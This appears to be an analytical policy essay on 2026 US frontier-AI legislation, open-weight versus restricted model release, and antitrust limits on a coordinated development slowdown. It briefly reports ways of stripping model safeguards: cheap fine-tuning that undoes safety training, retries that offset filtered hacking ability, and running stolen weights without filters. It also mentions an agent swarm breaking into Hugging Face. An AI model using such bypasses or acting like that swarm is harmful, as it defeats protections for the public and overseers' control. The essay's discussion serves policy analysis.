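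Days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, a bipartisan group in the House released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft copied California's revenue threshold of $500 million and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the group turned its rules for frontier developers into a stand-alone bill in July.

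The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but replaces the revenue test with two tests, both of which a developer must meet. The figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | report on each released model; incident reports within 72 hours |
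| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | safety framework; annual audit; registration |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without registering, but the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a developer that files a complete statement and pays the fee. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would instead license the assessors, called "independent verification organisations", which must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require this assessment.

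An assessor reports at least every six months and recommends corrections. It cannot stop a release itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully could go to prison.

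This is an emergency power, and developers would not need approval for an ordinary release. It applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. The bill also makes it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers have reason to want that limit, since in June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

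Congress has not passed any of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, with no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

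In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

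### Three developers under each law

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how the tests differ. The incumbent earns $40 billion a year and has spent $50 billion on AI development in three years. The start-up has raised $4 billion, spent $3 billion of it, and earned $20 million in total. It has trained one model, using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of computing that cost about $320 million. The adapter has 30 employees. It takes a model that someone else trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it for chemistry with another 10²³ FLOP, for about $160,000.

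| Law | Incumbent | Start-up | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | full duties | full duties | none |
| SB 53 | full duties | light duties | none |
| RAISE Act, as amended | full duties | light duties | none |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | full duties, with licensed assessor | light duties | unclear, light at most |

Size thresholds are hard to apply to start-ups, because a start-up with very little revenue may have a model as dangerous as an incumbent's. SB 1047 would have covered both companies on the same terms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the incumbent but don't require a safety framework from the start-up until its revenue passes $500 million.

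The start-up stays in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, although the Act's spending test looks designed to cover it. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill protects smaller innovators by tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". The start-up has invested three times the required $1 billion, but it has earned only $20 million, and the Act also requires earnings of more than $50 million.

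Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resembles this start-up in some ways. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts its valuation at $32 billion and the length of its website at about 320 words. Under the revenue test, a company that sells nothing could spend billions and never become a "large" developer. The lowest tier's reports are due only when a developer releases a model, so a developer that kept its models in-house would report little besides incidents. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap without affecting small companies, because few of them can spend $1 billion.

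The revenue test in California's SB 53 can also be too broad, because it counts revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that trained one model just above 10²⁶ FLOP would be subject to the law's full duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the chain would not be a large developer until it had spent $1 billion on AI.

The adapter would not have met SB 1047's threshold for modifications, which was at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 300 times what the adapter used, and a cost of more than $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that such modified versions were safe. SB 53 excludes the adapter because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

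The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it also counts the computation from the original training run towards the threshold but lacks California's phrase about the computation the company itself used. An official could argue that a company that adapts an existing model has trained a frontier model and must report on it. The sponsors surely don't intend this, and copying California's phrase would fix it. As in the EU, exempting companies that adapt models also exempts anyone who removes a model's safeguards with little computation.

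Like the EU's compute threshold, all four laws also miss developers such as DeepSeek that come close to the frontier with less computation, and they will miss more of them as methods improve. California's legislators foresaw this problem, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

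The FRONTIER Act would make such legislation harder to pass. Under the Act, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the targets.

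The FRONTIER Act's restriction on states covers developers of any AI model, including the many models below 10²⁶ FLOP that are exempt from the federal duties. A state could not require the developer of a small but dangerous model to disclose the model's risks, even though no federal rule would require it either. The restriction has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have ended after three years.

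A single federal rulebook helps entrants, who would otherwise pay lawyers to follow several similar state laws. Congress could override state rules only for developers that the federal duties cover, which would keep that benefit without leaving other developers exempt from both federal and state rules.

### The case that safety rules protect the leaders

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture. As Kahn describes Sacks's argument, the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. In August 2026 Sacks called Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in 2023, comparing AI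 executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition.

This suspicion goes back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule can also help leading companies without anyone intending it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, the websites they studied used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. The sites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent.

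Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt less capable models or companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

The texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act support him. Their heavier duties apply to Anthropic but not to any competitor with less than $500 million in revenue. If those duties cost $20 million a year, a company just over the threshold spends at most 4 percent of its revenue on them. Some companies might stay just below the threshold to avoid the duties, as Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that French firms bunch just under 50 employees, where extra labour rules begin. But an AI company whose revenue triples every year goes from $50 million to more than $500 million in a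 little over two years, and it is unlikely to give up that growth to avoid publishing a framework.

Sacks has a stronger case against Amodei's own proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* outlines a compute threshold but no revenue or spending threshold, so the hypothetical start-up would face the same mandatory tests as the incumbent. Testing delays would also harm the start-up more. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and each takes a testing team four weeks. Three teams can test only 39 a year, so the backlog would never clear, while four can test 52. A start-up with one model could wait behind several minor updates from an established company. Amodei suggests that authorised private organisations could do the testing, which would make it easier to add teams. The law could also let first-time applicants go first.

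The FRONTIER Act avoids a queue by letting developers release models without waiting for an assessment. The duty to hire an assessor doesn't begin until a year after the department has licensed one with room for a client, or later for a developer that has recently become very large. A shortage could still make assessors expensive, so the bill requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent.

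Most of the leading companies have opposed strict rules, which doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the bills. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Altman, who had asked for licensing in 2023, told the Senate in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

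For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. The method of influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting. Seventeen interviews can't show how common regulatory capture is, but later changes to legislation are consistent with the experts' concerns. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and most of its maximum fine, and the RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe releases.

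Companies are still helping to set the agenda. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and the House group released its draft, as Khan (2026) noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of a political group that announced more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

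Capture could persist in a subtler form even in laws with generous exemptions. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and according to its preamble, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If compliance costs $20 million a year and an incumbent already spends $15 million of that on its existing practices, the law adds only $5 million to its costs, while a newcomer that crosses the threshold must spend the full $20 million on a system modelled on its competitors' practices. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by letting the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, provided that the officials who write them have enough expertise of their own.

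## Open-weight release and restricted access

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers decide who may run a finished model. In autumn 2026, two developers made opposite choices. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and is available only to applicants Anthropic approves.

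### The terms of the two releases

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, through its own apps and paid service. The weights were available for download by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a custom licence. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, let companies sell services built on it, even services that competed with Moonshot, and required only that very large services display the model's name. A company would have to check that the new licence is as permissive before building a business on the new model.

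Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any paying customer can use Fable, directly or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers when the safeguards flag a request about hacking. Businesses can build applications on Fable, but Anthropic's commercial terms have long forbidden customers to use its services to build competing products or train competing models.

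Security teams can apply for access to Mythos through a programme that Anthropic reorganised into three tiers in October, as announced in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), individual researchers can apply for the first tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for the second, which covers simulated attacks. Higher tiers block fewer requests but require stricter identity checks and security. Biomedical researchers have a separate programme.

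| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | anyone | any paying customer | approved applicants |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $2 / $10 from Moonshot | $8 / $40 | $8 / $40 |
| Who can build a rival service on it | anyone, within the licence | nobody, under Anthropic's terms | nobody, under Anthropic's terms |
| What the provider can still change | its own hosted service and future versions | safeguards, price and access | safeguards, price and each customer's approval |

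### How open weights affect prices and entry

Open models usually trail the frontier, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came close. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. If each model needs the same number of tokens, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $4 on Kimi, $8 on Opus 5.5 and $16 on Fable 5.2.

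The published weights also make it hard for Moonshot to raise its price later. Any cloud company can run the same model, so if Moonshot charged much more than the cost of computing, another host could undercut it. This is close to Bertrand competition. Fable's customers, by contrast, have no independent supplier to switch to, because cloud companies offer it on Anthropic's terms.

A new host avoids the cost of training but still needs expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes. With chips that hold 192 gigabytes each, a host needs at least 15 of them, so in practice it would use two machines with eight chips each. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, a year costs

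16 × $4 × 8,760 hours ≈ $560,000.

That is about one seven-thousandth of the $4 billion cost of entry in the earlier example. Large hosts still have an advantage, because two machines can serve only a limited number of customers and the host pays for them even when they are idle.

Established American companies have used Kimi models in this way too. According to Fortune (2026), the coding start-up Cursor used one to help build its coding agent, the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work, and the laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data for its own model. These companies still depend on another developer to pre-train the next model. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the companies could keep using the versions they have, but those would soon be out of date.

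### What a provider can take back

Anthropic had to withdraw a model in June 2026, three days after releasing it. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the current versions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then.

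Nobody could have done this with published weights. The government might have forced an American website to remove the files, but existing copies would have kept working. Moonshot can publish a corrected version of Kimi, but users don't have to install it, and those who want to misuse the model have good reason not to. A licence gives Moonshot grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but is little help against an anonymous hacker.

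The same fact protects honest customers. In June, every business that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it at the same time for more than two weeks, which is a systemic risk in the financial sense. A bank with its own copy of Kimi could have kept working. Publishing weights therefore reduces systemic risk in the financial sense, but can increase it in the legal sense.

A provider of a hosted model can also change it in ways that are hard for customers to detect. When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found within a day that the weights were the same, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A company that runs its own copy of an open model knows it is still using the version it tested.

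Anthropic keeps control only while the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole them would have the model behind both Fable and Mythos and could run it without the filters.

### How much Moonshot's precaution achieved

Moonshot measured hacking ability with an internal test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model receives a short hint and the source code of software with a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version that Moonshot trained without removing any material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, K3.

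The released model fails 19 percent of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 percent, but it solves more than twice as many as its predecessor, K3. Filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points the model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth.

An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more often. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81 percent of the time in three attempts would succeed about 42.5 percent of the time in one. Five attempts would then give

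1 − 0.575⁵ ≈ 94 percent,

which is more than the unfiltered model achieves in three. Real attempts are not independent, because a flaw that defeats the model once will often defeat it again, so the precaution is worth somewhat more than this.

Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in later training. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. The removal had a limited effect, which is not surprising, since repairing a program requires much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

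Moonshot justifies the release by comparing it with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored higher, at 85.7 percent. This argument is based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do.

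The comparison with DeepSeek's model is fair because anyone can download that model too, but the comparison with closed models is weaker because the public can use those only with their safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get Mythos benefits from an open model that is nearly as capable. Moonshot's principle also allows open models to become more dangerous as fast as closed ones do, as long as they stay a few months behind.

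In July, government testers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the earlier K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. In their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, The Decoder reports. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

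That is less reassuring than it looks, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while K3's were on and did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro with different software, so its 81 percent cannot be compared with K3's 32 percent, but Moonshot's own figures suggest that much of the gap closed within about three months.

### How long safeguards last

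External filters on requests offer no lasting protection once a model's weights are public, because users can run the model without the filters. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little more protection. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 without harming its general abilities.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models still had little knowledge of the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. They could use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example from a web search, so filtering gives weaker protection when a model has tools.

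Moonshot's method resembles this one, but K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and the company filtered only the later stages of training. Hacking knowledge may also be harder to remove than biology, because a programming model needs information about how software fails but doesn't need virology. Somebody could also train K3.1 Pro on the missing material, though for a model of this size that takes expensive hardware, which rules out most amateurs but not a government.

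Safeguards on a hosted model can fail too, but the provider can repair them. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack worked on the older model that answers flagged requests, not on Fable itself. Anthropic could strengthen that model's safeguards or replace it with another model, and either change would reach every customer at once.

### US policy on open weights

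In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advised President Biden not to restrict open weights for the time being. It assessed their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the most capable models and be ready to act. The NTIA counted competition among the benefits of open weights, because they take some control of the market away from a few large developers.

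The Trump administration has been more enthusiastic about open-weight release. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that the decision to publish weights belongs to the developer but that the government should encourage it. The plan gives a competitive reason and a geopolitical one: start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, and American open models could become the standard abroad. Congress has not passed a law requiring permission to publish weights.

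The NTIA based its advice on evidence from 2024, when open models were much less capable. The joint test of K3 is the kind of monitoring the agency wanted, but the testers published their assessment after Moonshot had announced a release date for the weights, and a US agency could not have ordered a Chinese company to wait. The Chinese government may be better able to delay a release. AsiaOne reports that in October it proposed export controls that would ban the export of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. If the final rules covered general models with strong hacking skills, Moonshot might need the government's permission to publish the next Kimi model.

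### Chip controls as a limit on rivals

The United States has more influence over Moonshot through the chips the company uses to train its models. Export controls have kept the most advanced chips out of China for years. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the shortage had pushed the company towards research and efficiency, Fortune reports. But Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Forkast mentions reports that the company obtained some through Thailand.

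A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

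This would reduce competition even though Moonshot would stay in business. If the gap between its major releases grew from about six months to a year, its newest major model could get twice as old before Moonshot replaced it. If prices keep falling at the rate Roodman measured, by the end of that year the leaders could be selling the same level of capability for a thirteenth of the original price, and the old model would pose little threat to them. In the meantime, they could charge more for their best models.

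The rule would also hurt Moonshot's finances. According to Forkast, the company had to pause new subscriptions in July because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. American hosts have no such shortage and can sell access to Kimi's published weights, so the rule may shift revenue from Moonshot, which pays for training, to companies that don't.

The rule is a blunt safety measure. It slows the spread of powerful models that nobody can recall, but it does nothing about the copies already in circulation, and it applies to developers because they are Chinese, whether or not they take precautions. It covers Moonshot, which removed hacking material and published a comparison of the results, while a careless American developer could rent as many chips as it liked. A better rule for preventing misuse would grant licences to developers that pass an independent test before publishing weights,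 which would give Moonshot a reason to take further precautions. However, the rule's main aim is to slow China's progress in AI, so the loss of a competitor is partly intended.

Blocking distillation similarly keeps dangerous abilities from reaching models without safeguards while also protecting Anthropic's lead. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is a cheap way to catch up. Forkast notes that Anthropic has publicly complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held 16 million exchanges with its models, and that Moonshot did not respond to questions about distillation. According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 could pass suspected distillation attempts to an older model, as it did with requests about hacking.

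### Whether approved companies gain an advantage

The first companies with access to Mythos were mostly large. Anthropic shared the original version through Project Glasswing, which began in April with about 50 partners, including big technology, cloud, security and financial companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the project had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries by June. Smaller security teams could first apply through the new tiers in October, about six months after the first partners started.

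That order made sense for safety. A flaw in a widely used operating system threatens everyone who runs it, so giving its maker the model first protects the most people per approval. But several kinds of partner also sell security services, and they could spend six months learning to use a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy.

Approval for restricted access brings only a small advantage outside security and biology. According to paddo, safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a general programming test by 5.1 points, even though the tasks did not involve hacking. On a test of scientific work, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. Approval would hardly matter to a company that makes accounting software, but it matters a great deal to one that tests other companies' defences, because Fable passes much of that work to an older model.

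Open models limit this advantage. A small security company that Anthropic rejects can download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day without asking permission. Criminals can do the same, so open models weaken both Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper and the protection that its approvals provide.

Patent law offers a starting point for fair terms. Companies whose patents are part of a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones, usually promise to license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Courts have spent years deciding what price is fair. Setting a fair price should be less of a problem with Mythos, whose public price is the same as Fable's, so the disputes would be about who qualifies for access.

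Anthropic would therefore need to publish its security criteria, decide on applications by a deadline, and give reasons when it refuses. A rejected applicant should be able to appeal to someone outside the company, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. In 2025, for example, Anthropic cut most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A company is normally free to make that choice about an ordinary product, but the choice is harder to defend when businesses need the product to protect their customers, particularly if the company cites security as its reason.

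The conditions should also be no stricter than the danger requires. Users in the defensive tier must adopt phishing-resistant login by 15 December, which even a freelancer can afford. Restricting simulated attacks to organisations is harder on small competitors, because many capable testers work alone. Individuals could instead qualify with a professional certificate and a client's written permission for each test.

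Fair terms would have to cover data as well. Approved users must let Anthropic retain their data, which helps it detect misuse but could also reveal which flaws a security company looks for and how. Anthropic offers its own tool for finding flaws in code, so that information could be useful to it. The FTC's staff raised the same concern about cloud companies that could see their partners' business. Anthropic could address this concern by letting only its misuse investigators see the data. It is also developing a system that would keep prompts and answers on the customer's infrastructure and check them there automatically, so it could monitor for misuse without holding a competitor's records.

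## The 2026 proposal to slow development together and antitrust law

Anthropic can decide by itself who may use Mythos, because US antitrust law normally leaves a company free to choose its customers. It would need a legal defence if it decided this jointly with OpenAI, or if the two agreed to hold back their next models for three months. In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers publicly discussed slowing down together, and four of their customers sued six days later.

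### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, so it doesn't apply to a company that slows development for its own reasons, even if every competitor does the same.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it, such as a better product. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them or what effect they had. Price-fixing is the usual example, but agreements to limit output are also illegal per se. Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause resembles an agreement to limit output, because rivals promise each other to hold back new models.

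The outcome of a case can depend on whether the court applies the rule of reason or the per se rule. If three developers agreed to delay models that are dangerously good at hacking, under the rule of reason they could present their test results and argue that the delay was short and that they kept competing with their existing models. Under the per se rule the court would not consider this defense, and the plaintiffs would only have to prove the agreement and their own losses.

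Courts judge some limits on output under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), American universities had restricted the number of football games on television. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, but it still struck down the restriction. Developers could argue that joint safety testing also needs agreed rules, including rules for what happens when a model fails. That is harder to argue for a general slowdown, since a company can make an AI model without help from its competitors.

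Agreements to slow down research are rare, but in 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay devices that reduce air pollution. The companies settled that year, so no court ruled on the charge.

### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, including better quality, and that judges could not make an exception for an industry in which they believed otherwise.

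Even under the rule of reason, a court counts only benefits to competition, so the ruling in *Professional Engineers* holds whether or not the engineers were sincere or cheap bridges really are more dangerous. Suppose a three-month pause removes a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack that would cost $500 billion, but costs customers $1 billion by delaying improvements. The expected benefit is $5 billion, so a safety regulator would approve the pause. A judge following *Professional Engineers* would have to ignore the $5 billion, because it comes from reducing competition, and count only the $1 billion loss.

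Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more generously, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. The second reason doesn't distinguish AI much from engineering, since most people who drive over a badly designed bridge didn't hire its engineer. The difference in scale is more convincing, but a company's lawyers can't rely on a judge to make new law.

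Developers have a better defence when safety work also helps competition. Common tests, for example, let customers compare models and buy with confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that they used only models already on the market, and suggests that this may have been because they feared regulators. The defence offers little protection to an agreement to withhold a product that customers want.

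### How the design of a pause affects the legal risk

The most detailed plan for a pause is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and tells the other developers, who stop working on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes several versions of the scheme, and Felstead compares their legal risks.

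| Version | What makes a developer pause | Agreement between competitors | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | public pressure | none | low |
| Shared auditor | its own contract with an auditor that all developers use | indirect | moderate |
| Formal agreement | a contract with its competitors | explicit | high, possibly illegal per se |

In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to slow down. Public pressure may not be enough to persuade them. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute collected tens of thousands of signatures for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused.

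Developers could still violate antitrust law if each signed a separate contract with an auditor instead of contracting with one another, because courts consider how an arrangement works as well as its form. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although Apple had signed a separate contract with each one. A shared auditor creates a similar problem if OpenAI's failed test requires Google to stop work too. The auditor could avoid this by requiring a pause only from the developer whose model failed, but then competitors with similar models could keep working.

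A pause is hard to enforce without the very terms that make it legally dangerous. Suppose a developer that secretly keeps training during a three-month pause gains $3 billion in later profits. If inspectors catch cheating half the time, the penalty must exceed $6 billion to remove the temptation, because

0.5 × $6 billion = $3 billion.

If better inspections catch 90 percent of cheating, a penalty of about $3.3 billion is enough. Either way, the developers need a contract that fines a company billions of dollars for improving its product. A plaintiff could use that contract to prove that the agreement existed, what its terms were and that the companies expected to be bound by it.

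A promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but as Felstead points out, assisting a competitor presumably requires the competitor's consent. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an agreement between the two companies to restrict output.

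### The calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that can design their own successors. The essay said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The employees' petition for an internationally coordinated slowdown followed in July.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents than the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but he now argued that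 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

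The plan has a legal advantage in that if every company invites evaluators on its own initiative, each can learn whether the others have really slowed down without signing anything with them. This makes a voluntary slowdown easier to trust, but competition authorities know this kind of monitoring from other markets, where companies that can watch each other closely find it easier to keep prices high without an agreement.

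To limit the speed of development, companies would have to do more than share information, and Amodei acknowledged the difficulty. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the US government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, responded favourably the same day.

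Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Whether Altman was right depends on what the companies are working on together. They can probably develop common safety tests under existing law, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models would be very risky without an exemption.

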